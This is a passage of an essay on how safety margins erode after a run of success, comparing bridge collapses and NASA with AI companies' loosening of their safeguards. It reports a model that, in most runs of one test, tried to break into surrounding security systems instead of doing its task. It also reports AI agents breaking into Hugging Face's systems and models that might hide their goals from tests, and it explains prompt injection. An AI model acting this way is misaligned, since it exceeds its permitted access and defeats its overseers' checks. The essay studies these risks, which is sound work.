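If failure does make organizations more careful, the effect may not last. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argue that organizations alternate between focusing on safety and on other goals. A serious error draws attention to safety. As time passes, other goals regain priority and people forget some of what they learned, which makes another serious error more likely. They studied drug companies, where safety competes with developing new products.

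This theory matches the history of bridges more closely than the launch study does, because it covers both the loss and the return of caution. It does not require a fixed interval between disasters. But it concerns what an organization pays attention to, and a company can shift its attention while keeping its old safety rules. To show that a safety margin has eroded, researchers would also have to measure the rules.

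NASA's history partly fits the theory that failure restores caution. According to a NASA article on the agency's culture (2013), the human spaceflight program recovered its focus on safety "for a number of years" after Challenger. People who wanted to cut costs turned to robotic spacecraft instead. They criticized the Cassini mission to Saturn for its size, complexity and cost, and mocked it as "Battlestar Galactica". When the Mars Observer spacecraft failed in 1993, its loss became a further argument against traditional project management and for working faster and more cheaply.

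Caution had also weakened in the shuttle program by 2003. Roberto (*Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen*, 2008) writes that the Columbia investigators found organizational problems similar to those behind Challenger and wondered why NASA had not corrected them. They worked closely with Diane Vaughan and again found that the agency had normalized deviance. Foam had struck the orbiter on at least seven earlier launches, according to *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News).

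An organization can remember what went wrong last time and still repeat the way of thinking that led to it. NASA redesigned the booster joint after Challenger, and no later shuttle was lost because of that joint, but the change in attitude did not last as long as the repair. Columbia's crew died because of a different part, which had its own history of damage that people had learned to accept.

### What engineers changed after bridge collapses

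Bridge engineers also responded to disasters with specific repairs. After the Dee Bridge collapse, a royal commission ran loaded carriages over iron bars and reported in 1849 that a moving load could bend a bar further than the same load standing still. The commission advised that the load on a cast-iron railway girder should never exceed one-sixth of its breaking load, a factor of safety of 6. But it opposed laws on the form of bridges because it thought they would hold back improvement.

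Engineers stopped building the trussed cast-iron girders that had failed at the Dee and turned to wrought iron for long spans. But they kept using plain cast-iron beams for short ones, and some of these broke too. One gave way under a train at Inverythan in Scotland in 1882, killing five people. Another broke near Norwood Junction in London in 1891, and railway companies then began replacing cast-iron bridges in large numbers. Engineers had abandoned the trussed girder quickly, but the profession took more than forty years to act fully on the weakness of cast iron.

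After the Tay disaster, the Board of Trade adopted a standard wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot for railway bridges. Engineers kept building trusses, but American Scientist notes that they paid more attention to detail and designed for much stronger winds. The second Tay Bridge looked far more substantial than the first. The massive Forth Bridge had to be visibly strong because Fowler and Baker also meant it to restore public confidence in the railway.

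The 56-pound figure may have been more than a structure of that size needed. Baker set up wind gauges at the site and found that a large board recorded less pressure per square foot than a small one, because a gust rarely strikes a wide area with full force at once. Such evidence can justify a smaller allowance. The engineers of the Quebec Bridge allowed unusually high stresses without comparable evidence about large compression members.

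Engineers can also respond to a failure by giving up on a type of bridge. After 1907 they no longer considered the cantilever an alternative to the suspension bridge for the longest spans. This avoided the need to design ever larger compression members, but it did not preserve the safety margins of suspension bridges, which soon became lighter.

The Tacoma Narrows collapse led engineers to test bridge decks in wind tunnels. The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950 with the same main span, had open trusses 33 feet deep instead of solid girders 8 feet deep, which reduced the ratio of span to depth from 350 to 85. The collapse also changed how engineers regarded past failures. In *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures*, Petroski writes that the profession came to recognize them as major sources of insight and judgment.

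Designers later made decks shallow again. The Severn Bridge between England and Wales, which opened in 1966, has a main span of 3,240 feet and a deck only 10 feet deep. Its span-to-depth ratio of 324 is close to Tacoma's, but its deck is a streamlined closed box that resists twisting much better. Its designers reduced the depth because they had measured the effect on stability in a wind tunnel, whereas Moisseiff had relied on a calculation that left out the deck's motion.

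Tests of a bridge deck apply only to the shape that engineers tested. In May 2020 the Humen Bridge in China began to move up and down in waves after maintenance crews placed temporary barriers along the edges of its deck, changing the flow of air. The bridge survived and workers removed the barriers, but its 23 years of service had given no evidence about how the deck would behave with them in place.

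After the box-girder collapses of 1970, the British government appointed a committee under the physicist Alec Merrison. Its design rules, published in 1973, took account of the slight bows in steel plates and the stresses left by welding. They also limited how far a fabricated plate could depart from its intended shape. Engineers checked existing box girders against the new requirements and strengthened many of them. The committee also called for independent checks of the finished design and the method of erection.

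The Merrison rules were complicated, and a national bridge standard replaced them in the 1980s. But the standard kept allowances for imperfect plates, and independent checking became normal practice for major British highway bridges. Both remained in use after many of the engineers who learned these lessons had retired.

Across these cases, safety margins seem to have lasted better when engineers tied them to a particular failure mode and wrote them into a test or rule than when engineers only resolved to be careful. But reforms this specific did not prevent the next collapse, because it involved a different failure mode. Rules about wind could not protect the Quebec Bridge from buckling, and wind-tunnel tests in the 1940s did not show how a thin box girder would behave during construction.

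### Whether disasters are necessary

Starbuck and Milliken thought people may need disasters to halt mistaken progress. A disaster stops the work and gives outsiders the authority to ask questions insiders had stopped asking.

They also doubted how much people learn from a disaster. Investigators know the outcome, so they tend to see a clearer series of errors than anyone could have seen at the time. An organization may then replace the faulty part and the managers responsible, and go back to trimming other safety margins. Judging by outcomes also makes it hard to tell whether the lesson was correct, since any change will seem to work as long as no new disaster occurs.

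Engineers have restored margins on several bridges without a fatal collapse to prompt them. The owners of the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge stiffened its moving deck, engineers at Dongting Lake added dampers to swaying cables, and the closure of London's Millennium Bridge led to repairs and years of research on crowds. Each problem was visible and embarrassing, and the remedy was affordable. This suggests that people need a clear sign that something is wrong, but not necessarily deaths. The Bronx-Whitestone's owners, however, added the stiffening truss only after the Tacoma collapse had shown that a moving deck could fail.

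In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the sociologist Barry Turner argued that many catastrophes develop over an incubation period of years, during which people overlook or misread the signs of danger. Roberto describes this work as the start of a long series of behavioral studies of failure. If Turner was right, reviewers who knew what to look for could find something to correct several years before a disaster.

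### Protecting a margin without a collapse

A designer can begin by recording why each margin exists. If designers in the 1930s had read a note explaining that the stiffening truss controlled motion in the wind, they would have known that a traffic calculation was not enough to justify removing it. The note's writer could also have specified what evidence would justify a change, such as a test of the new deck in wind.

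A written record of why a design has extra strength can keep people from forgetting the reasons, but it works less well for failure modes that nobody has identified. Both I-beams and O-rings can have weaknesses that nobody knew about when the record was made. An honest designer would have to write that some of the extra strength is there for unknown dangers, and a manager looking for savings would probably question that entry first. Hansson's argument for the lifeboats applies here, because the reserve is most valuable where the calculation is wrong.

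Case histories can provide some of the information missing from a single project's records. John Roebling wrote that he discussed the weak points of suspension bridges to show "how much caution is necessary", and he is the best historical example of an engineer who used other people's failures to decide what safety margins to keep in his bridges.

Knowledge of past failures doesn't always reach the engineers who need it. SpaceX's first rocket, the Falcon 1, failed three times before it succeeded. The Space Review's *All things old are new again* notes that some of the causes resembled those of launch failures decades earlier, and suggests that the company could have learned about them sooner and at lower cost. But the suspension bridge designers of the 1930s already knew about the old collapses and had dismissed them as irrelevant. Teachers therefore need to explain the mechanism of a failure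 and the conditions under which it could recur, as well as tell the story. The historical examples are encouraging, but they don't test whether engineers who take such courses design safer structures.

Independent checking guards against relying on one consultant's reputation, as happened with the Quebec and Tacoma Narrows bridges. An outside engineer has less reason to defend the original decision and may catch an arithmetic mistake or an unjustified increase in stress. The check is much less useful if the reviewer applies the same accepted method, because both calculations will leave out the same effect. To detect a margin eroded by past success, the reviewer would have to ask how the new structure differs from earlier ones and which failure modes the method ignores.

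A review can also fail because it is too narrow, and a signed check can then make everyone more confident in a design without making it safer. The footbridge at Florida International University had an independent design check before it collapsed in 2018. Federal investigators found that the reviewing firm had not analyzed the connections between the truss members or the stages of construction, and it missed the design error that led to the collapse.

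Confidential reporting lets engineers warn others of problems before anyone is hurt. NASA has run such a system for American aviation since 1976. British structural engineers set up theirs, now called Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures, in 2005. People send in accounts of errors and near misses, and staff remove identifying details before publishing the lessons. This protects junior engineers who would not openly criticize their employers.

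Engineers Ireland has asked whether structural engineers can use near misses to anticipate catastrophic failures. This is harder for them than for airlines, because two aircraft that pass too close leave a radar record, while a bridge that has nearly buckled may look much as it did before. Near-miss reports are most useful when there is something to observe, such as a deck that moves in the wind, a plate that bows during construction, or a calculation error that someone finds after the bridge has opened.

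Some evidence suggests that managers can make people pay more attention to near misses. According to BYU News, Madsen and colleagues found that NASA staff recorded more near misses and made better use of them when leaders stressed safety and a project's importance. Columbia flew during a period when staff reported few near misses. In three experiments, messages about accountability, a project's significance and the need to avoid risk led business students and NASA managers and contractors to examine near misses more critically.

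These results concern attention and reporting, not the number of accidents. A rise in reports can mean that a system has become more dangerous or that people have become more willing to report problems. An organization that rewards a drop in reports may teach its staff to stop sending them. To find out whether reports protect safety margins, researchers would have to trace which design changes resulted from them.

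Alfred Pugsley tried to identify projects that were prone to failure before anything went wrong. In a 1973 paper he proposed looking for these conditions:

- new or unusual materials, methods of construction or types of structure
- the experience and organization of the design and construction teams
- the amount of research and development behind the design
- the industrial, financial and political climate around the project

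Most of the items on Pugsley's list do not appear in a factor of safety. A bridge can satisfy every rule on stress even if its builders are inexperienced, its budget is too small and its type is unfamiliar. The list would draw attention to all three at once. David Blockley developed the idea with a more detailed set of statements about a project. For each of the 23 accidents he studied, he judged how far each statement applied and how important it had been.

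Blockley showed that engineers could describe failures in this way, but he could not show that the indicators predict failure, because he was scoring accidents that had already happened. Someone who knows that a bridge fell may rate its team as less competent or its design as more unusual. The George Washington Bridge, which still stands, would also have looked alarming in 1931.

The rarity of collapses creates a further difficulty. Suppose that one bridge in 10,000 will fail, and that a checklist flags 90 percent of the bridges that will fail but also 20 percent of those that won't. In this invented example, the chance that a flagged bridge will fail is

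0.9 × 0.0001 / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.00045

or about 1 in 2,200. The flag multiplies the risk by 4.5, which may well justify a wind-tunnel test or a second review. It would not justify treating the bridge as likely to fall. An authority that canceled every flagged project would stop more than 2,000 sound bridges for each one that would have failed.

The indicators are therefore most useful for deciding where to spend a limited checking budget. Engineers could test them by scoring many projects at the design stage and recording what the extra checks found. They would not have to wait for collapses, because a reviewer who finds an overlooked failure mode in the plans has already shown that the margin was smaller than the designers believed.

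## AI companies' safeguards from one release to the next

AI companies release new models several times a year and decide how much protection each one needs. A safeguard is any measure that limits harm from a model, such as tests before release, limits on access, monitoring, isolation, or a rule that a person must approve certain actions. Safeguards cost money, delay products and block some legitimate users. If several releases pass without trouble, safeguards can start to look wasteful, like extra steel in a bridge.

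A change counts as success-driven erosion if it meets four conditions:

1. A safeguard existed.
2. The company released models under it without serious harm.
3. The company then relaxed the safeguard.
4. The uneventful record was one of its reasons.

The fourth condition is the hardest to establish, because companies choose which reasons to publish. A company's admission that competition led it to weaken a rule is fairly credible because it is embarrassing. But a company that relaxed a rule because nothing had gone wrong might describe the change as an improvement in method. Published texts can therefore show that success was a reason for a change, but they can't rule it out.

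The test also misses the margin a company loses when it keeps the same safeguards while its models become more capable, since the demand on the safeguards rises. Nineteenth-century railways lost margin in the same way when they ran heavier locomotives over old bridges.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing news stories. It had trained the model in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. As a safeguard, OpenAI held back the larger versions at first. It released the version with 124 million parameters in February, the one with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

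In a paper quoted by VentureBeat, researchers wrote that larger models tend to write more coherent text and might be easier to misuse. Spacing out the models' releases gave them time to study the risks and apply what they learned from the smaller models to the larger ones.

In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the largest model within a few months, unless its research partners' findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version gave it reason not to. In November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the largest model. The decision meets all four conditions, and OpenAI had announced in advance that it would consider any misuse of the smaller model.

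OpenAI had other reasons to release the largest version of GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three largest versions, each about twice the size of the one before. The scores were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, so the last doubling raised the score by only 0.19, compared with 0.65 for the previous one. Withholding the model also protected people less than it had in February, because more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and other developers had released larger models by November.

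Some findings pointed the other way. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognized about 95 percent of the largest model's text, but in August the company had said that a useful detector would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. If one article in a hundred is machine-written and a detector judges both kinds correctly 95 percent of the time, people will have written about 84 percent of the articles it flags. At 99.9 percent accuracy, that share falls to about 9 percent. OpenAI acknowledged that its detector was not good enough to use alone.

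The lack of reported misuse was weak evidence that the new model was safe to release. The 774-million version had been public for only about three months, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The credibility scores were better evidence because they came from testing the new model directly, although they covered only one way it could cause harm. OpenAI could not reverse the release, because anyone could keep a copy of the published model.

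Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had staged the release of its own model, Grover, praised the gradual approach but questioned whether the fanfare was warranted. If Etzioni was right that the danger was small, the GPT-2 rollout showed how to organize a staged release but did not test whether one would contain a dangerous model.

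### What the companies relaxed after 2023

In September 2023 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which linked safeguards to capabilities. If a model became able to give serious help to someone making biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to protect it with a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes the old policy as including a commitment to pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted broadly similar frameworks.

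The table shows the clearest relaxations by Anthropic and OpenAI since then.

| Date | Company | Old rule | New rule | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct. 2024 | Anthropic | Test models every three months | Test them every six months | Avoid rushed, poorer tests |
| Apr. 2025 | OpenAI | Track persuasion as a possible source of severe harm | Handle it through usage rules and investigations of misuse | It doesn't meet the new criteria for severe harm |
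| Apr. 2025 | OpenAI | No announced allowance for rivals' weaker safeguards | May lower its own if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker ones | The rival's model would limit what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard excludes highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones | Anthropic called the revision minor |
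| Feb. 2026 | Anthropic | Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Publish safety goals and risk reports, with no general pledge to pause | Unclear thresholds, politics, competition, and measures one company cannot carry out alone |

### Anthropic's lapses and the longer test interval

Of the five changes, the October 2024 one is the best candidate for success-driven erosion. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of changes to the policy that it finished its latest tests three days late, and that its staff used the time to get better performance out of the model, which made the tests more informative. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

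Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found other lapses. Some tests did not use basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. Tests in one area were not designed to establish the policy's "6x scaling buffer", which was meant to give warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic concluded that all the lapses posed minimal risk and that its policies needed more flexibility.

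Anthropic judged its lapses harmless and then loosened the rule, which resembles Vaughan's normalization of deviance. A three-day delay might have justified a short grace period, but Anthropic doubled the interval between rounds of tests. In its favor, it published the lapses and promised to track compliance better. It also had a plausible argument that one careful round of tests is worth more than two hurried ones, so past success was one of several reasons for the change.

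The buffer was a safety margin. Anthropic said its methods could not predict capabilities well enough to confirm the buffer, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. It considered this safe "at present" because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew. A designer who extends a bridge type makes a similar assumption about effects that have been small so far.

The May 2025 change to the security standard doesn't meet the test. The standard, which protects a model's parameters from theft, first took effect that same month, so Anthropic had no record of operating under it that could have made the company overconfident. Narrowing a requirement just as it takes effect suggests that it was difficult or expensive to meet, although Anthropic did not give that reason in its log.

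### The end of the pledge to pause

The most important relaxation came in February 2026. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for rewriting its policy:

- It could no longer tell clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high either.
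- Governments had moved slowly on safety and had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. A report by the research organization RAND described the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

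The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic publishes safety goals and grades its own progress, but does not treat the goals as hard commitments. It also publishes reports on the risk from its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. In April, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

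The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and relying on arguments it finds reasonable itself. He adds that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

This change does not meet the fourth condition. Anthropic did not argue that its models had proved harmless, and it admitted that the case for low biological risk had become weaker. It cited its success with the ASL-3 safeguards as evidence that they were practical, which is a reason to keep them. Competition, politics and the difficulty of the requirements explain the decision. The absence of a disaster may have contributed indirectly by making it easier for governments to neglect safety, but that is an inference and not something Anthropic claimed.

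A company that drops a binding rule because of competition has as little protection left as one that drops it out of complacency, but the remedies differ. Better analysis of past releases could correct misplaced confidence, whereas only regulation or an agreement among companies would relieve competitive pressure.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research that could speed up AI development. A model rated High could make existing kinds of severe harm more likely, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model rated Critical could create new kinds of severe harm, so it needs safeguards during development as well.

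When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion from the tracked capabilities. It argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It did not claim that earlier releases had shown persuasion to be harmless. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that tests for the ability to spread disinformation had gone from mandatory to voluntary. The revision narrowed the range of dangers the framework covered, and a safety margin against biological misuse does not protect against mass manipulation.

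Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. In the September version it added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tracks, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. Both companies could see much the same public record of misuse, so that record alone cannot explain their opposite decisions. DeepMind's February version had recommended some measures to the whole industry, on the grounds that they would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones. A similar argument later formed part of Anthropic's reasoning.

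The most disputed part of OpenAI's revision, set out in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), was that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and establish that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

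The reasoning is similar to one of the arguments for releasing GPT-2 in full. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, refusing them prevents less harm. But the argument works only for misuse. Losing control of an OpenAI model would be just as dangerous if a rival's model were also badly controlled. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival also gives little assurance if the rival has almost no safeguards.

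OpenAI explicitly rejected inferring future safety from past success. In a footnote to the framework, it noted that experience with earlier releases helps in judging existing risks, but that new risks may require significant safeguards against harms that have "never been realized". It also explained that its earlier models had been safe to release because they were not capable enough to cause severe harm, even without safeguards. Their clean record was therefore not evidence that the safeguards worked. Limited capability had kept those models safe, as weight had kept the George Washington Bridge safe, and the next model might not be limited in the same way.

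OpenAI's framework lets the company rely on earlier results for near copies of a model. If a model has not reached the High level, a smaller or slightly modified version of it ordinarily needs no new safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability. This is a reasonable use of a good record, provided someone checks whether such a gain is likely.

### Testing time before release

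In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023. The Financial Times had reported that testers now had days to test some models, down from months.

OpenAI's framework offers a partial explanation. The company was releasing improved models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up. Experts would occasionally run slower, deeper studies to check that the automated tests measured the right things. Every model covered by the framework gets the automated tests, and the safety advisory group decides whether more evidence is needed.

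Testing can get shorter without getting worse, because a program can run thousands of questions overnight and a team that has tested five models may need less time for the sixth. But automated tests check for the dangers their designers thought of, and people need time to explore a model and find the others. The reports of shorter reviews are evidence of faster releases and perhaps of competition, but they do not show that OpenAI cut testing time because earlier models had caused no trouble.

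Some evidence takes longer to collect than the time between model releases. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial of whether its models helped people with biological work. The results were ambiguous, and the company noted that more powerful models become available before such studies finish. Unless companies wait for this kind of evidence, the best studies will always be of models they have already replaced.

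### Stricter ratings and restricted access

OpenAI also tightened its safeguards before anyone had suffered the harm they were meant to prevent. In July 2025, as a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can use websites and run code, as High capability in biology without firm evidence that the system could help a novice make a biological weapon. In February 2026 it gave GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, the first precautionary High rating in cybersecurity.

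These decisions suggest that good results don't always lead to weaker safeguards. OpenAI had released many models without a catastrophe, but it still responded to what tests suggested about the next one. Unlike NASA's shuttle managers, OpenAI's managers in these cases required more protection as capabilities rose.

GPT-6 Astra was a harder test because the framework required OpenAI to halt development of Critical models until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company had also said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework that month.

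OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after a security incident in July, then resumed it on a smaller scale under stricter controls. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and concluded that the company's safeguards were sufficient for release. The release began two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on whether safeguards developed for one model count as the standard it had promised to specify first.

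OpenAI's safeguards for Astra were stricter than for earlier models. The company limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it later to people who defend computer systems. In tests of attempts to get around its rules on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had separate programs to catch some of the requests Astra didn't refuse.

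These precautions will also inconvenience legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could slow or stop work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI expects more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and plans to reduce unnecessary interruptions and widen access.

That easing will be a good case for the four-part test. If OpenAI widens access because several months have passed without a reported attack, it will be relying on the uneventful record. If it first shows that a revised monitor stops fewer legitimate tasks and just as many attacks, it will have measured the effect of the change. With each adjustment, OpenAI could publish how many legitimate tasks and how many attacks the monitor stops, so outsiders could tell which basis it used.

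### Revisions in late 2026

Most changes that companies announced between October and December 2026 added safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company had also introduced safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI accepted that these requirements would slow its releases and said it had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

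Anthropic met one of its published safety goals in October, according to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). It had built an automated system to search for ways around its protections against biological weapons, and compared the results with those of outside participants who earned rewards for finding such weaknesses between April and September. Anthropic removed the goal from its list only because it had met it. A direct comparison like this would also be a sound basis for replacing one safeguard with another.

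Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported in November, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. An AI system wrote the Swedish article and an editor reviewed it, so it is weak evidence for the details.

That month Anthropic's chief executive argued explicitly from success, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had made many mistakes but that "our track record validates the overall strategy" (Amodei, 2026). He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators and would limit the speed of AI development, and he did not use the record to argue for fewer safeguards. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incidents.

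OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Under the proposal, companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability. The limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grew.

Whether a rising limit of this kind works well depends on where the confidence behind it comes from. OpenAI suggests that the criteria for the first level should focus on how well people can monitor a model, which it has found becomes harder as models become more capable. The confidence would then come from measurement. If the companies instead raised the limit after every few releases without incident, they would be repeating the margin-cutting example.

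The proposed metric also has problems. OpenAI favors perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without getting closer to a limit defined mainly by perplexity.

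### The case for iterative deployment

AI developers often defend releasing models gradually, a practice called iterative deployment. A company releases a somewhat better model, watches how people use and misuse it, fixes the faults, and then releases the next one. OpenAI's *Safety at every step* says that the company uses real-world feedback to make its AI safer. The alternative is to develop a much more powerful model in private and release it to a public that has had no practice with anything similar.

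The argument has strengths. Millions of users try things that no test team would think of, and they find common faults quickly. Companies can then improve their safeguards while the models are still too weak to do the worst damage. Anthropic has been improving its filters for dangerous biological requests since it introduced them in May 2025, and OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026. Smaller steps also make each new model more like the last, so evidence about one applies better to the next.

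Gradual release can reveal a problem early only if the problem causes minor failures before major ones. A model that writes insecure code will produce thousands of minor faults before it contributes to a major one, so the companies can count those faults and see whether a repair works. But a model that could help a terrorist make a new disease may show no sign of this in ordinary use, because almost nobody asks for such help and those who do have reason to disguise their requests.

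For rare dangers, the relevant count is the number of serious attempts to cause harm, not the number of conversations. Suppose ten capable groups have tried to use a model for a serious attack and all have failed. The chance that the next such group succeeds could still be as high as 26 percent, by the same 95 percent bound that applies to any run of ten successes. A billion harmless conversations would not lower that figure. In practice, a company won't know whether ten groups have tried or none.

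Developers also need to be able to stop or reverse a release if it reveals a problem. A company can restrict a model within hours if it runs the model on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that others have downloaded, such as the last version of GPT-2 that OpenAI released. Some dangers arise before release, while the model is in training or when the company's own staff use it, so customer feedback comes too late.

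### How much one model's record says about the next

A more basic objection to iterative deployment is that each AI model differs from the last, whereas thirty bridges can share one design. A new model may have more parameters, different training and new tools, and its developers do not choose its abilities one by one. OpenAI accepts part of this objection. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company said it was hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

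Behavior can change a great deal between successive models. In 56 percent of runs of one OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. The newer model, Astra, never did so in the same test. This was an improvement, but Sol's record would have been a poor guide to Astra's behavior, and a good record could be just as poor a guide to a successor that behaves worse.

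Defenders of iterative deployment can answer that some abilities improve smoothly. GPT-2's credibility scores rose by small amounts as the model grew, and Anthropic observed something similar about capabilities in 2024. When change is smooth, a company that takes small steps should see early signs of trouble, just as a designer may see a beam sag before it breaks. The disagreement is therefore partly empirical, and the answer may differ from one danger to another. Developers could examine it by recording before each release what they expect the new model to be able to do, then comparing the forecast with the results. Frequent surprises would mean that earlier models were weak evidence about the next one.

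Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its current models are unlikely to have severe misalignment that nobody has noticed, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. It bases this conclusion partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models, and also on the company's training methods and direct tests of the models. Among the limitations, it lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. METR, which evaluates AI models, questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

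Using the record as one of several arguments is much more defensible than relying on it alone, but the arguments may share a weakness. A model that could hide its goals would behave well in ordinary use and might also behave well in tests, so both kinds of evidence could be misleading. Experience with earlier models is most useful here if those models were too limited to hide a problem, because then their good behavior was probably genuine. But that limitation also makes the experience weaker evidence about a new model that can hide one.

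## Access granted to AI agents and the incidents of 2026

The user of an AI agent decides how much it may do without asking. A programmer can approve every command, or let the agent change files and run programs by itself for an hour. Wider access saves time, but a mistake can do more damage before anyone notices. Users tend to grant more access as they gain experience. In 2026, AI developers discovered that agents they were testing had broken into outside computer systems.

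### Mistaking quiet for security

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger compared the spread of AI agents to the decisions that preceded the Challenger accident. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, applies Vaughan's term to the growing reliance on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and agents. He considers these models unreliable and thinks designers should treat them as untrusted. Companies nevertheless let the models' output trigger actions with real consequences. This usually goes well, so they become less careful or stop having people check the work.

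The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, endorsed the argument and quoted its main claim, that organizations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Both men worry especially about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that reads it may follow them as if they came from its user. An agent that has read thousands of harmless pages has not been tested against such instructions. As companies give agents access to more data and money, attackers also gain more from hijacking them, so the number of past attacks may be a poor guide to the future.

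Rehberger's case differs from NASA's in that a company that has never been attacked through its agents has no damage to examine, whereas NASA's engineers had damaged seals. Such a company is more like the designers who thinned suspension bridges, and it has less chance of correcting itself.

Willison asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before a famous attack caused serious economic harm. In January 2026 he forecast a disaster like Challenger involving AI agents. As with Petroski's forecast of a bridge failure around 2000, whether it came true depends on which events count. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The break-in made headlines, but it killed nobody and no outside attacker had planted instructions. Willison (2026) filed it on his blog under "accidental cyberattacks".

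### What users do as they gain experience

In February 2026, Anthropic published measurements of users' behavior based on millions of interactions with its models. Many were with Claude Code, its agent for programmers, which by default asks for approval before each action. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions.

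Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* says they step in when a task is complex or something looks unusual. The longest stretches the agent worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* notes that this growth was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't fully explain it.

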